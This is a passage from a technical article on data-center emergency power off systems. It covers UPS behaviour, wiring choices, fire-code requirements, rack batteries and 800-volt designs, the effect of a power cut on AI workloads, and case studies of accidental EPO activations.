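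The most reliable place to cut power is as close to the racks as possible, for example at the main breaker in each PDU. Opening that breaker stops the current whichever of these paths it took. It doesn't shut down the UPS, so the trip circuit must also signal the UPS and its battery breaker where the code or the AHJ requires them to shut off.

### One UPS family with three results

Two models from the same product line can respond quite differently to the same signal. Schneider Electric's *Symmetra PX1-PX2; What happens when PX1, PX2 and 250/500K PX is EPO'd* lists what each size does:

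| Model | Devices that act on the EPO signal | Effect on the UPS output |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40 and 80 kW | The system enable switch turns off, the battery's DC breaker trips, and the mains-feed breaker in the matching PDU trips | Off |
| 100 kW | Only the battery breakers trip | Stays on unless the upstream breaker has a shunt trip |
| 250 and 500 kW | All the battery breakers and Q2, Schneider's usual label for the output breaker, trip | Off |

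The 100-kilowatt unit is the most worrying because pressing the button while utility power is available disconnects the battery but leaves the racks running. The room loses its backup power, and firefighters gain no protection. Schneider fixes this with a shunt trip for the breaker upstream of the UPS, but sells it as an option. Without it, the UPS can have a working EPO input even though the button doesn't cut power to the racks.

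A company that outgrows an 80-kilowatt unit could replace it with the 100-kilowatt one, reconnect the same two wires from the same button, and end up with a button that no longer cuts power to the racks. Testing the EPO input alone would not reveal the problem, because the battery breakers would trip as the manufacturer intended, so someone also has to check for voltage at the racks.

The smaller models also rely on a breaker outside the UPS, in Schneider's own PDU. Another drawback is that they don't log EPO events, so staff who arrive after an accidental press and find the room dark have to work out what happened from breaker positions and other equipment.

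### Circuits that trip when a loop closes or opens

Installers can wire the control loop as a normally open or normally closed circuit. In a normally open circuit, no current flows until someone presses the button and closes the contacts. In a normally closed circuit, current flows all the time and pressing the button interrupts it. *EPO in Single Systems*, a UPS wiring guide, allows either type to use a plain contact, which the UPS powers, or an outside 24-volt supply.

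If a wire breaks or a terminal corrodes in the normally open circuit, the room keeps running and the button looks normal, so the fault may go unnoticed until someone presses the button during a fire. If the circuit relies on an outside 24-volt supply, the same thing can happen when that supply fails, because pressing the button then applies no voltage.

In a normally closed circuit, a broken wire has the same effect as a press, so the fault is obvious but the room loses power. In the 9355 manual, Eaton requires a connection of no more than 10 ohms between the two pins to keep the UPS running. By a rough calculation for copper, the thinnest wire Eaton allows, 0.32 square millimeters, reaches that limit when the button is about 93 meters away, and the recommended wire, 0.82 square millimeters, reaches it at about 240 meters. A loose screw or dirty switch contact shortens both distances. Animals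 are also a hazard, and Schneider Electric advises using rodent repellent with the Easy 3S.

Normally closed wiring can also fail silently if something joins the two wires before they reach the button, because the UPS then detects a closed loop even when the button is pressed. A UPS with an unused normally closed input won't run without a link across the terminals, so manufacturers supply one. Eaton, for example, calls for a jumper wire. If an electrician later connects a button and forgets to remove the jumper, pressing the button does nothing.

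Operators worried about outages tend to prefer the normally open circuit, while fire officials have reason to prefer the normally closed one. A common compromise is a supervised circuit like those in fire alarm systems. The installer fits a resistor at the far end of a normally open loop, and the panel passes a small current through it. Pressing the button raises the current and a broken wire stops it, so the panel can respond to a break by sounding a trouble signal instead of cutting the power. A short across the wires also raises the current, so the panel may still treat it as a press.

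NFPA 75 requires the fire alarm panel to monitor the disconnect's power supply. That monitoring detects a dead supply, but it would miss a broken wire or a burned-out shunt coil beyond a working supply.

### Latching, reset and testing

Eaton requires a latching button, which stays in after someone presses it until it is deliberately released, often with a twist or a key. The UPS and the tripped breakers would stay off even if the button sprang back, but an ordinary contactor could close again and restore power to a room where someone had just cut it.

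Releasing the button should not restore power by itself. For its 225 to 275 kVA unit, Thomas & Betts tells the operator to find and clear the cause of the shutdown, reset the switch, and then follow the normal startup procedure. In Vertiv's startup procedure for a single unit, the operator confirms that the input, bypass and battery breakers are open, closes the rectifier's supply and waits for the control screen to come up. The operator then closes the bypass supply, the battery breakers and the breaker to the racks, checking at each stage, and finally starts the inverter. Alarms from the shutdown may remain on the screen, and Vertiv asks customers to call technical support to clear them. On a system of several units, the output wiring can also keep the controls powered.

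Restoring power was more manual in the contactor rooms that Satchell described. Staff switched off every breaker in the panel, reset the contactor, and then turned the breakers back on one at a time. This sequence avoids the surge that hundreds of servers would cause by starting together.

A complete test of an EPO involves pressing the button and checking that every rack loses power, so the best time for it is before the servers arrive. Few operators would accept it afterwards. Technicians can instead test the system in parts, for example by disconnecting the breaker coils and checking that the right voltage reaches each set of wires when someone presses the button. This confirms that the button, the loop and the relays work, but not that a coil that has sat idle for ten years will still release the breaker's latch. Reconnecting the coils incorrectly can also black out the room.

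With the racks on a maintenance bypass, a team can also let the UPS and its battery breakers trip, provided it first isolates the commands to the bypass and PDU breakers. An auxiliary switch, a small contact inside a breaker that signals its position, lets the team confirm that the breaker opened instead of inferring it from the command. Schneider Electric requires one in each battery breaker on the Galaxy VS, and the UPS can monitor two such breakers. The PDU breakers still need their own test, which usually has to wait for a planned shutdown.

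### When gas or smoke triggers the shutdown

An EPO circuit can accept a signal from a machine as well as from a button. Liebert allows an automatic contact in the same circuit, and Eaton suggests a thermal relay that shuts down the UPS if the room gets too hot. Fire codes add other triggers, some of which apply even if the room has no button.

Gas suppression systems trigger the most drastic shutdown. Many computer rooms use a "clean agent", a gas that puts out a fire without soaking the equipment. The gas fills the room once and then slowly leaks away, so heat from a faulty circuit that is still live can restart the fire when the concentration falls. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, by the electrical engineer Matthew Danowski, quotes clause 8.4.2.1 of the 2013 edition of NFPA 75. Under that clause, power to all the electronic equipment must go off when a system that floods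 the room with gas activates, unless the standard's risk considerations indicate "the need for continuous power".

The owner can therefore use a risk assessment to avoid the automatic shutdown, although the clause on the manual disconnect contains no such permission. Danowski gives emergency services and hospitals as examples of sites where losing the computers might endanger more people than leaving them on. He recommends documenting the analysis and, where NFPA 75 is law, getting the AHJ to approve it. Without the automatic shutdown, the gas may have to put out a fire while the faulty equipment still has power. The current edition of NFPA 75 is from 2024 (Burke, 2024), so a designer should check the clause's number and wording in that edition before relying on the 2013 text.

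An older version of the US military's fire protection criteria, *UFC 3-600-01*, called for sprinklers throughout the building and for power to go off when the fire protection system activated. Gas suppression was an optional supplement. Sprinklers strengthen the case for cutting the power, because water on live equipment damages it and can endanger people nearby.

Air-handling systems that would carry the gas out of the room must also stop when it discharges, under clause 8.4.5 of the 2013 edition. EC&M explains that the main cooling units in most data centers only recirculate air, so they can usually keep running. Units that bring in outside air or exhaust air from the room have to stop. The main units must stop too if they would push gas into a space, such as the gap under a raised floor, that the designer didn't include when calculating how much gas to install.

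Smoke triggers a different shutdown, which stops the fans and leaves the servers on. Two documents cover it, and they put the detectors in different places:

- NFPA 90A, the standard for air-conditioning and ventilation systems, calls for detectors on the supply side of systems that move more than 2,000 cubic feet of air a minute. A detector that senses smoke must stop its fan.
- The International Mechanical Code (IMC), a model code from the International Code Council, calls for them on the return side above the same size. If several air handlers share a supply or return space, all of them must shut down.

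These are the 2015 rules as EC&M describes them. Both documents have newer editions, including one for 2024. Few places adopt NFPA 90A directly, but it can apply through NFPA's more widely adopted Life Safety Code, which refers to it.

The shared-space rule could stop all the cooling in a data hall, though Danowski notes that the IT equipment would probably go down too. Without cooling, 200 kilowatts of servers in one of the 1,500-square-foot rooms described earlier, with a three-meter ceiling, would heat the air by about 24°C a minute if the air absorbed all the heat. Walls, floors and metal racks would absorb much of it, and servers slow down or switch off when they overheat, but the staff would still have only minutes to react.

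Most data centers avoid this under the IMC, which exempts a system that can't spread smoke beyond the room where the fire is. Cooling units that recirculate air inside one hall usually qualify, but rooftop units usually don't. EC&M reports no such exemption in NFPA 90A, so a hall that is exempt under the IMC may still have to comply with NFPA 90A.

EC&M also warns against using the room's general smoke detectors to stop the fans, because they often control the gas or the sprinklers as well. A false alarm could then stop the cooling and bring the room a step closer to a gas release, which may cut the power. However, David Greenwald, a fire protection engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, told the NFPA committee that standard duct detectors may be too slow for supercomputer rooms and suggested optical or air-sampling types.

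Closing the dampers finishes isolating the air. Many dampers have a motor that holds the blades open against a spring, so they close when the motor loses power. The same relay panel can stop the fans and close the dampers in response to either a button or a smoke detector.

Another proposal in the NFPA collection would go well beyond these triggers. Oleg Tsyganok of AIM-SAFENET submitted advisory text about a branded system that uses fiber-optic sensors and AI to predict faults, then isolates the supply at three levels in less than one cycle of the current (under 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz). A conventional breaker with a shunt trip generally takes longer. The proposal includes no test results, and a wrong prediction could cut power to a room with no fault.

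### From press to dark racks

This example uses the same 200-kilowatt room, with a UPS next door and no batteries in the racks. The UPS is running normally and the maintenance bypass is not in use. Pressing the button opens a normally closed loop. A relay panel then signals the UPS and trips the PDU breakers, the cooling supply and the breakers upstream of the UPS. The figures below marked as assumptions are ordinary engineering values, and the rest come from the manuals.

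| Time after the press | What happens | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The button's contacts open | Starting point |
| About 20 milliseconds | The relay panel sends its commands | Assumption |
| About 70 milliseconds | The PDU breakers open, and current to the racks stops | Assumption of 50 milliseconds for a breaker |
| About 90 milliseconds | The servers' power supplies use up their stored energy, and the racks go dark | Assumption of 20 milliseconds |
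| 10 to 15 seconds | The UPS finishes powering down | Eaton's figure for the much smaller 9355 |
| 5 minutes | The UPS capacitors should have discharged | Schneider Electric and Vertiv |

The racks lose power about a tenth of a second after someone presses the button. Even if every assumed time were doubled, the total would be less than a fifth of a second, far less time than anyone needs to reach the button.

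The result depends more on which breakers the circuit controls. If the PDU breakers had no trips, the racks would stay on until the UPS dropped its output. Thomas & Betts says its larger unit does this immediately, while Eaton gives 10 to 15 seconds for the whole power-down and doesn't specify when the output stops. If the maintenance bypass breaker were closed and neither it nor the PDU breakers had trips, the racks would keep running even though the relay panel worked and the UPS shut down.

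## What goes dead and what stays live

A correctly wired EPO cuts power to the racks in its room or zone and stops the cooling units that serve only those racks. Much of the equipment around the racks still has power. If the racks contain batteries, some equipment inside them may too.

### The room after a press

| Equipment | Usual state | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, storage and network switches in the zone | Dead | Rack batteries, or a supply path that the trip circuit misses |
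| Cooling units dedicated to the zone | Dead | A shared system may keep running behind closed dampers |
| Lights, door locks and wall outlets | Live | Some sites cut every circuit in the room |
| Fire alarm and smoke detectors | Live | They normally have their own batteries |
| Other rooms and zones | Live | An owner may link several zones to one control |
| Cables crossing the zone to feed other areas | Live | The route the installer chose |
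| Supply side of the opened breakers | Live | Another breaker may open further upstream |
| Utility service and main switchgear | Live | Someone has to open them separately |
| UPS batteries | Disconnected from the racks but still charged | The trip circuit doesn't discharge them |

Sites differ most on the smaller loads. In the data centers where Satchell worked, the lights, convenience outlets and door locks stayed on. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off*, a notice for server room users, describes a system that cuts every electrical circuit in the room. The code permits both. Working lights help people get out, but an extension cord plugged into a live outlet is still dangerous if it lies in water.

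An open breaker removes power only from the side facing the load. If the trip opens the main breaker in a PDU, every rack the PDU feeds goes dead, but the cables entering its cabinet stay live, and a firefighter who forces the cabinet open could touch them. Tripping a breaker outside the room as well removes that danger. Overhead power lines are harder to deal with, because a line that crosses one zone may feed the next.

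The batteries remain hazardous after the breaker opens. A large UPS connects many cells in series, often to several hundred volts, and that voltage stays at the battery terminals. For rooms with large lead-acid or nickel-cadmium systems, NFPA 75 requires door signs warning of the batteries and of energized circuits.

### Batteries inside the equipment

The exemption limits each power source to 750 volt-amperes but sets no total for a rack. Forty servers in one rack, each with a 700 volt-ampere battery, could therefore supply 28 kilovolt-amperes, and on a literal reading every battery would be exempt. An authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) might refuse to approve that, since a firefighter would still face a rack full of live parts.

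IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* describes some older IBM servers with built-in batteries outside the trip circuit. When someone uses the room's EPO, the batteries take over and the servers keep running. To prevent this, the installer can run a cable from the room's EPO to the server's own emergency control. The room's button then disconnects both the power cords and the battery, and the server loses everything in its working memory. Once the installer has uncovered the socket for this cable, the server won't start until the cable is in place.

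Richard Kluge of NEBScore, who is affiliated with the telecom standards group ATIS, has proposed that the next NFPA 75 cap lithium batteries inside IT equipment at 25 grams of "lithium content equivalent", which Kluge compares to a laptop battery. By the usual conversion of 0.3 grams per ampere-hour of cell capacity, the cap is about 300 watt-hours, closer to three large laptop batteries. A battery that size could supply 750 watts for 24 minutes. Kluge wants to limit the spread of fire, and the proposal wouldn't require the battery to switch off when someone presses the button.

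### Battery backup in AI racks

Many AI data centers now put much larger batteries, called battery backup units (BBUs), in or beside the racks. Google has one at the bottom of every rack of its Ironwood AI chips, according to *ESS in High-Density AI Infrastructure* (Gerber, 2026), a talk by the founder of an energy storage company. Gerber quotes Google's reasons for this arrangement, including that it confines a battery failure to a single rack and serves to "eliminate intermediate points of failure between the UPS and machines".

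An EPO breaker is one of those intermediate points. When the BBU is inside the rack, no room breaker sits between the battery and the servers, so if the button trips only the PDU, the BBU responds as it would to a utility outage and keeps the servers on.

How long they stay on depends on the design. Huntington and Tu's *800 VDC Architecture*, an NVIDIA white paper, describes a set of four 20-kilowatt BBUs that supplies 80 kilowatts for 60 seconds. Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 1* describes a BBU that supplies 15 kilowatts for four minutes and is built to Open Rack Version 3, a shared rack design from the industry group Open Compute Project. In that time, the system can save vital data and move its work to another data center. The batteries could also keep a rack live for one to four minutes after the room's breakers opened, or longer if it was lightly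 loaded.

The present disconnect rule seems to cover these batteries. A 20-kilowatt BBU is about 27 times the small-source limit, and section 645.11 requires the disconnect to separate a UPS battery in the room from its load. A BBU does the job of a UPS, so an AHJ has good reason to treat it as one and require the button to disconnect it. The difficulty is that the battery equipment must be able to accept the button's signal, and someone must connect it.

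Some manufacturers provide for this. Vertiv's *12VDC Power System* covers a shelf of power converters and BBUs for Open Compute racks, and its wiring diagram includes a connection labeled "EPO Signal". OmniOn Power (2023) lists a plug-in lead-acid battery with two status lights that both turn amber when the EPO is active. A designer would still need to confirm which parts of each product stop delivering power.

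These products make it plausible that a rack battery can respond to a room's EPO, but they don't show that every Open Compute BBU accepts the signal or that installers usually connect it. In a hall of 500 racks with a BBU in each, the signal has to reach every rack. One loose connector would leave a rack live after the others shut down, and checking for voltage at the PDU would not detect it.

Guidance on rack batteries has concentrated on how they burn. Gerber describes several gaps:

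- The 2026 edition of NFPA 855, the standard for stationary energy storage, addresses indoor batteries in dedicated rooms, but not BBUs spread across thousands of racks.
- A data sheet from the insurer FM excludes lithium-ion BBUs in server racks.
- An Open Compute specification requires a fire test of the whole rack and permits no external flames, but doesn't address battery chemistry, charging or aging.

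Filling these gaps would make a battery fire less likely to spread, but it wouldn't necessarily give firefighters a way to turn off the battery's output. Open Compute guidance may help with that. Americase International, which contributed to the group's January 2026 paper on data center batteries, lists emergency response among the paper's subjects. Charles Macaulay of Microsoft proposed adding a heading for rack-mounted BBUs to NFPA 75, with only the word "Reserved" beneath it.

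### 800-volt direct current

AI racks draw so much power that supplying them at low voltage takes very large currents. The newest NVIDIA rack design in Huntington and Tu's paper supports up to 330 kilowatts. Delivering that much power takes about 6,100 amperes at 54 volts, compared with about 410 amperes at 800 volts.

The higher voltage doesn't take the racks outside the disconnect rule. The 2026 NEC defines information technology equipment as equipment rated at 1,000 volts or less, so an 800-volt rack still qualifies. The breakers have to move, however, because the direct current can come from several places. Huntington and Tu describe three layouts:

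| Layout | Source of the 800-volt supply | What a room trip would have to open |
|---|---|---|
| Power rack, due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026 | A rack of about 660 kilowatts beside the computing racks | The cable to each computing rack, or both the incoming supply and the BBU output |
| Power center, expected in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest | A unit of up to 2 megawatts at the end of a row | The breakers on the row's direct-current supply |
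| Power block | An outdoor unit of about 4.8 megawatts | The supply between the block and the racks, including any backup feed |

The last column is an inference from the wiring. In the power rack, the BBUs and power supplies feed the same 800-volt cable, so opening only the incoming breakers would leave the batteries running the computers. The power center's distribution equipment has shunt-trip functions that an EPO could operate. With power blocks, a fast transfer switch can move the racks to a spare block when their usual one fails. If the button opened only the usual feed ahead of that switch, the spare would restore power.

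In NVIDIA's designs with row-level distribution, a contactor stays open until the cable connector is fully inserted and locked, and opens again when the connector is released, so that technicians can plug and unplug cables safely. An EPO could also remove the 800-volt supply from every rack by interrupting the contactors' control signals, but a designer would have to add that circuit.

A manual cutoff may matter more in these buildings because a fault doesn't always stop the power. Huntington and Tu recommend insulation monitors for the part of the system between the power source and the row. These monitors can raise an alarm without an immediate shutdown, so if water created a small leakage path to ground, an alarm might go off while the conductors stayed live.

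Siemens' *Protections for Data Centers Powered by Direct Current* adds that batteries and solar panels can connect directly to a direct-current bus, with no transfer switch. That simplifies backup power, but opening the utility feed leaves the batteries and panels connected. A trip has to separate the racks from the bus or disconnect every source on it.

The codes give designers little help with these choices so far. Flex, which makes power equipment, says detailed guidance for 800-volt data centers is still maturing. In a proposal for NFPA 75, Kelly Nicolello asks for a working group to study modern data centers but doesn't offer wording for an 800-volt disconnect.

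### Large lithium-ion systems

Operators also use lithium-ion batteries in central UPS rooms and in outdoor storage systems that can exchange power with the grid. A trip in one data hall normally disconnects that hall's racks from these batteries, which may keep supplying other halls.

That is enough for a fire among the racks but not for one in the battery. A damaged lithium-ion cell can enter thermal runaway, in which its chemical reactions generate heat faster than the heat can escape. The reactions don't need outside current, so opening a breaker won't stop them. Gerber notes that these batteries can reignite hours later, while a clean-agent system typically holds its gas in the room for ten minutes. One site in Virginia had four battery fires within a year, which its operator blamed on a battery defect.

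Stopping the ventilation may make a battery fire more dangerous. The HVAC disconnect helps keep smoke and any clean agent inside the room, but lithium-ion batteries give off flammable gas as they fail, and Gerber says protecting them requires active ventilation on an emergency power supply. A room with batteries in its racks therefore needs both containment and ventilation, and Gerber finds no settled engineering practice for reconciling the two. A designer could put the battery exhaust on a separate control, but the AHJ would have to agree that the HVAC disconnect doesn't have to stop it.

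NFPA 75 has detailed rules for lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries, but for lithium-ion it mostly refers the designer to Chapter 52 of NFPA's general fire code. Nicolello argues that data centers increasingly install energy storage systems "while calling them UPS", and has proposed that any lithium-ion UPS above 20 kilowatt-hours comply with NFPA 855. A related proposal would require three feet of space around such a unit unless fire tests justified less.

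Central systems would exceed the threshold far more easily than rack batteries. A central UPS that could run 3.1 megawatts of computers for five minutes would need about 260 kilowatt-hours, 13 times the threshold. Sets of NVIDIA's BBUs running the same load for 60 seconds would deliver about 52 kilowatt-hours in total, but only 1.3 each. The rule might apply if an AHJ added the sets together, but probably wouldn't if it counted them separately. Neither of Nicolello's proposals would change what the button has to disconnect.

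### Liquid cooling

Whether the button stops a liquid cooling system depends on where its pumps get their power. Pumps in a cabinet among the racks may share the racks' PDU and stop when the racks do. Pumps in a plant room usually have their own supply and keep running unless someone has wired them into the EPO. NFPA 75's section on separate coolant systems requires only an alarm for loss of liquid, so it doesn't settle whether the button stops the pumps.

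Once the racks are off, they don't need coolant, because the chips stop producing heat almost at once. If a pipe has broken, pumps that keep running can do harm by pushing more liquid onto the floor and the equipment. But if the pumps stop while BBUs keep the racks on, the coolant heats up quickly. In a 100-kilowatt rack containing an assumed 20 liters of water, the water would warm by more than a degree Celsius every second. The chips should protect themselves by slowing down or shutting off, but the crew would have lost the cooling without making the rack safe.

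Leaks also threaten the batteries. Lee Kaiser, the fire protection contractor, warns in a proposed note to NFPA 75 that water sprayed onto lithium-ion cells has caused fires. He adds that staff regularly connect and disconnect cooling tubes, which raises the risk of spray. Kaiser would require protection for batteries near those connections. Macaulay proposed noncombustible coolant, connectors that don't drip, and leak alarms that sound where someone is always on duty. Nicolello also asked for leak detection. None of these proposals would make the disconnect shut off the pumps.

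Immersion cooling puts whole servers in tanks of liquid. Cutting the power stops electrical faults inside the tank, but some systems that concern Nicolello use a combustible liquid, so a large amount of warm fuel remains after the power is off.

### What an abrupt cut does to data

Servers keep the data they are working on in memory chips that need continuous power. When the racks lose power, that data disappears within seconds. Data on solid-state drives, hard disks and tape remains because those devices don't need power to retain it.

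A program may report a file as saved while part of it is still in a memory buffer. Cutting the power at that moment can lose the latest changes or leave a database inconsistent, which is why EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* (2012) warns of both data loss and corruption. Many storage systems limit the damage with small backup capacitors or with a log that lets them undo half-finished changes. Staff usually restart the servers, check the files and repeat any interrupted work.

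An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are normally kept as files in storage, and each group of processors running the model loads a copy into memory. Pressing the button erases the copies in that zone's memory but leaves the files intact. Users lose any answers in progress there, but servers elsewhere with their own copies can keep running. When power returns, the affected servers load the weights again.

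Training is more vulnerable to a power cut because the weights change constantly. To limit the loss, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the other values it needs to resume. A sudden cut loses the work done since the last complete checkpoint. If the cut comes while the software is writing a checkpoint, that file may be useless, so operators keep earlier ones. A checkpoint stored in the area that lost power survives, but unless there is a copy elsewhere, nobody can read it until the storage has power again.

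Fire and water can destroy data and equipment that a power cut would leave intact. Gerber cites reports that government data was permanently lost after a lithium-ion battery fire at a South Korean data center in September 2025. Cutting the power promptly can improve the chances of recovery. An advisory annex to NFPA 75 urges owners to disconnect wet or smoke-contaminated electronics immediately, because voltage in the circuits can plate contaminants onto the boards. According to the annex, technicians can restore even fully submerged equipment.

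### One press on a 300-megawatt campus

The computers on a hypothetical campus draw 300 megawatts. The campus has six buildings with eight data halls each, and the owner has divided every hall into two zones with separate EPO buttons. That makes 96 zones of 3.125 megawatts each. This example assumes that each button works correctly, disconnects any rack batteries in its zone and has no link to another zone.

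| Compared with | Power | Share that one press removes |
|---|---|---|
| The zone | 3.125 MW | 100% |
| The hall | 6.25 MW | 50% |
| A training run across four halls | 25 MW | 12.5% |
| The building | 50 MW | 6.25% |
| The campus | 300 MW | About 1% |

The run in the table uses a little more power than the 22 megawatts that Gerber lists for training OpenAI's GPT-4. The run is synchronized, meaning the processors work through each step together and exchange results before starting the next. A step typically takes about a second, according to Gerber.

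When someone presses the button, one of the run's eight zones loses power. The processors in the other seven finish what they can of the current step, then wait for results from the zone that is off. In an ordinary synchronized run, training stops in all four halls within a second or two, although seven-eighths of the machines still have power. After a set waiting time, the software reports a failure and ends the job. Some training systems can instead drop the missing machines and continue more slowly.

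The campus's power use could fall by much more than 3.1 megawatts. If the waiting processors and their servers dropped to a third of their normal draw, an assumption for this example, the seven live zones would use 14.6 megawatts less, bringing the total fall to about 17.7 megawatts, or 6% of the campus's power use. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes research with Microsoft and OpenAI on how synchronized training produces power swings large enough to affect the grid. The stalled halls would still be live, and their power use would rise again when the job restarted.

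The run can restart while the zone is still dark. The operator can load the last checkpoint onto the seven remaining zones, if the software can adapt to fewer machines, or bring in spare machines from another hall. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the run would lose 15 minutes of work on average, plus the time needed to restart. Fifteen minutes is about 0.01% of a 100-day run. The delay would be longer if the dark zone held the only copy of the checkpoint, or if it held network switches that the other halls depended on.

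Zone size affects the result as much as campus size does. Gerber describes a site in Abilene, Texas, with about 40 data halls of 25 megawatts each. If a hall that size were a single zone, one press could cut power to every machine in the example's training run.

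## Accidental and mistaken activations

None of the EPO outages described below involved a fire. In one, a guard pressed the button thinking it would silence an alarm. In another, someone probably hit it by accident. In the most recent, electrical work triggered the EPO circuit without anyone pressing the button.

Operators have little reason to publicize outages caused by accidental or mistaken activations, so good accounts are scarce. The most detailed ones come from a state investigation and from companies that owed their customers an explanation.

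### Minneapolis, 2026

Cologix, which rents out data center space, lost both UPS systems at its MIN1 site in Minneapolis at 1:53 p.m. on August 6, according to its incident report to customers (Cologix, 2026). An old remote EPO line connected both systems to a panel in an electrical room that the landlord controlled. Someone from outside the company was working on or investigating the building's wiring, and contact inside the panel completed the EPO circuit. The UPS systems then shut down, as they should on an EPO signal.

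Having two UPS systems didn't prevent the outage, because the same control path ran to both. The outage also affected some customers in other Cologix facilities because they connected to the network through MIN1. Staff reset the units and restored normal power at 2:48 p.m.

Cologix did not confirm the cause until 10:05 the next morning, about twenty hours after the failure, when its staff and the UPS vendor matched the event logs to the forgotten line. They disconnected the line that afternoon. If the two UPS systems had been among the models that don't log EPO events, the company might have recorded their simultaneous failure as unexplained.

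### The New York subway control center, 2021

On the evening of August 29, 2021, about half of the trains running on the New York subway stopped after its Rail Control Center lost power. The stoppage stranded more than 600 riders on 80 trains, Newsday reported. Many riders climbed down onto the tracks, which prolonged the disruption because emergency crews had to search the tunnels before trains could run again.

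The first explanation was a backup power failure, not a button press. According to Newsday's early coverage, the utility, Con Edison, had a voltage dip at 8:25 p.m. and the center's batteries took over, but the generators never started, an alert that should have warned the staff failed, and the batteries ran out after about 45 minutes. The timing was consistent with this account, since the center lost power at 9:06 p.m., 41 minutes after the dip.

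HDR and WSP, two engineering firms that the state hired, concluded instead that everything connected to one PDU lost power at 9:06 because someone had activated the unit's emergency button, according to Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error*. Staff reset the PDU's breakers at 10:30, and all the center's systems were back to normal at 11:15. Bloomberg reported that the firms also found the utility's interruption lasted only milliseconds and could not by itself explain the failure.

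The evidence that someone pressed the button is stronger than the evidence that it was an accident. The governor's office said, in a statement quoted by NBC New York, that "preliminary indications" were that someone might have pressed it accidentally, because the plastic guard over it was missing. A missing guard makes an accident easier but doesn't prove that one happened, and Bloomberg describes the worker as unidentified. Janno Lieber, then acting head of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, said in CBS News' *Officials* that it "appears" that somebody pushed the button accidentally.

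The most plausible explanation is that someone hit the button by accident. Several pieces of mechanical equipment in the building had stopped soon after the dip, which may have brought people to the electrical equipment at about that time. The day after the outage, the governor said in remarks published by the MTA that there was no indication of malicious action, but this is weak evidence about the button press because the review that discovered it had not yet begun.

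WSP said the maintenance staff took far too long to restore power. HDR blamed both the way the center organized its maintenance and its lack of a proper system for monitoring power distribution. With such a system, staff could have seen which PDU was off without searching for it.

### A slammed door at Backblaze

In *Don't Push That Button*, Gleb Budman, chief executive of the online backup company Backblaze, told customers about an outage at the rented data center that held their data. A security guard entered the facility at 7:35 p.m., and the door slammed behind the guard. The jolt opened the protective cover on an EPO switch, setting off alarms, but the servers kept running. The guard then pressed the button to try to stop the noise, which cut power to the whole zone.

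The guard pressed the button deliberately but misunderstood what it did. The alarm on the cover was meant to discourage people from touching the button, but it led the guard to press it, because a large red button beside a sounding alarm looks like the way to turn the alarm off.

The duty engineer escalated the problem within a minute, and power was back by 8:03 p.m. Backblaze took much longer to restart its service. It had more than 5,000 hard drives in the facility and chose to check every system before letting customers use it. The simplest web pages returned within minutes and account pages the next morning. The company expected backups to resume that afternoon and everything else to work by evening.

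### Trinity's two outages

Trinity Information Services, a healthcare company in Michigan, opened a new data center in the spring of 2003. Tom Roberts, who managed the facility, told TechTarget that the EPO shut it down on Easter Sunday, while the company was still bringing its clinical applications online. The shutdown caused mass confusion. The building had EPO buttons throughout, and any of them could shut down the data center.

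Roberts took the problem to the local fire marshal, who agreed that the data center was too important to lose this way. The fire authority let Trinity keep the EPO in bypass, so that pressing the button would do nothing unless the facilities staff had first enabled it. But the building's drawings contained a mistake, and Roberts didn't know that a loop of wiring ran around the bypass. In 2008 the EPO shut down the data center again.

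TechTarget doesn't give the trigger or duration of either outage, so the Trinity case is better evidence about bypasses than about what sets off an EPO. For five years the staff relied on a bypass that did not work. A full test would have exposed the extra loop, but it would also have risked causing the outage the bypass was meant to prevent.

### How long the disruption lasted

The other three operators gave enough times to compare how long the equipment was off with how long people felt the effects.

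| Case | What lost power | Time to restore power | Time until service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cologix, 2026 | The load on both UPS systems at one site | 55 minutes | Customers began reporting recovery after 1 hour 43 minutes |
| New York subway, 2021 | Everything on one PDU | 1 hour 24 minutes | 2 hours 9 minutes for the control center, and about five hours in all for the subway by Bloomberg's account |
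| Backblaze | One zone | No more than 28 minutes | About a day, by the company's estimate |

Backblaze had the shortest power cut and the longest recovery. How long users are affected depends mostly on what the equipment was doing and how carefully the operator restarts it. The size of the area that lost power is also a poor guide to the disruption, since the loss of a single PDU stopped half a subway system.

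### What sets off an EPO

Mistaking an EPO button for a door release is the easiest mistake to understand, because many secure rooms have a button beside the exit that unlocks the door, and before 2011 the NEC called for EPO controls at the principal exits too. Network operators tell an old story about a computer room that had automatic sliding doors and one ordinary door with a large black button beside it. Someone leaving by the ordinary door pushed the button and stopped a job that had been running all day and all night. The team lost all the work because it had ignored a rule requiring it to save restart points every 20 minutes.

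People also press the button out of curiosity. Popovitch (2007), in *PG&E on data centre cooling*, recalled a tour of a hosting site on which a newly hired manager remarked that an uncovered red button by the door was too inviting, then pushed it while asking what it did. The lights and all the equipment on that floor went off. Staff in the operations center, which still had power, hadn't noticed anything wrong. Chuck Goolsbee, whose message Popovitch was answering, mentioned a 2005 incident in Seattle in which an unescorted customer pushed the button. These secondhand or unnamed cases are weaker evidence than an operator's own report, but they show that the button can be pressed in ordinary circumstances.

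Tests and demonstrations also go wrong. Morrow (2021), in *Famous operational issues*, quotes a message from Tony Finch, whose workplace had fitted a cover over the button after a series of accidental presses. A colleague pressed the button to show that the cover worked, but it was a different kind of cover, which let the button go down and then locked it there. Morrow also recounts a story from a government site where building engineers copied the key to the main power switch, tried the copy in the switch and blacked out the buildings. A week later they did the same with another copy. That was a main switch, not an EPO, but any control that only cuts power carries the same danger.

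Wiring faults and electrical work can trip the circuit without anyone pressing the button, as happened in Minneapolis. Old sites are more exposed to this because their wiring stays in place after the people who know about it have left. Cologix's staff didn't know that a line from the landlord's panel still ran to their equipment, and Roberts had drawings that left out a loop.

A power failure can itself activate an EPO. Fermilab's *Controls POR*, the outage procedure for the US physics laboratory's computer rooms, warns that the EPO will activate if the UPS runs out before the power returns, without anyone pressing a button. One likely explanation is a trip device that needs power from the UPS to stay closed. The EPO then has to be reset during the recovery, but the racks were about to lose power anyway.

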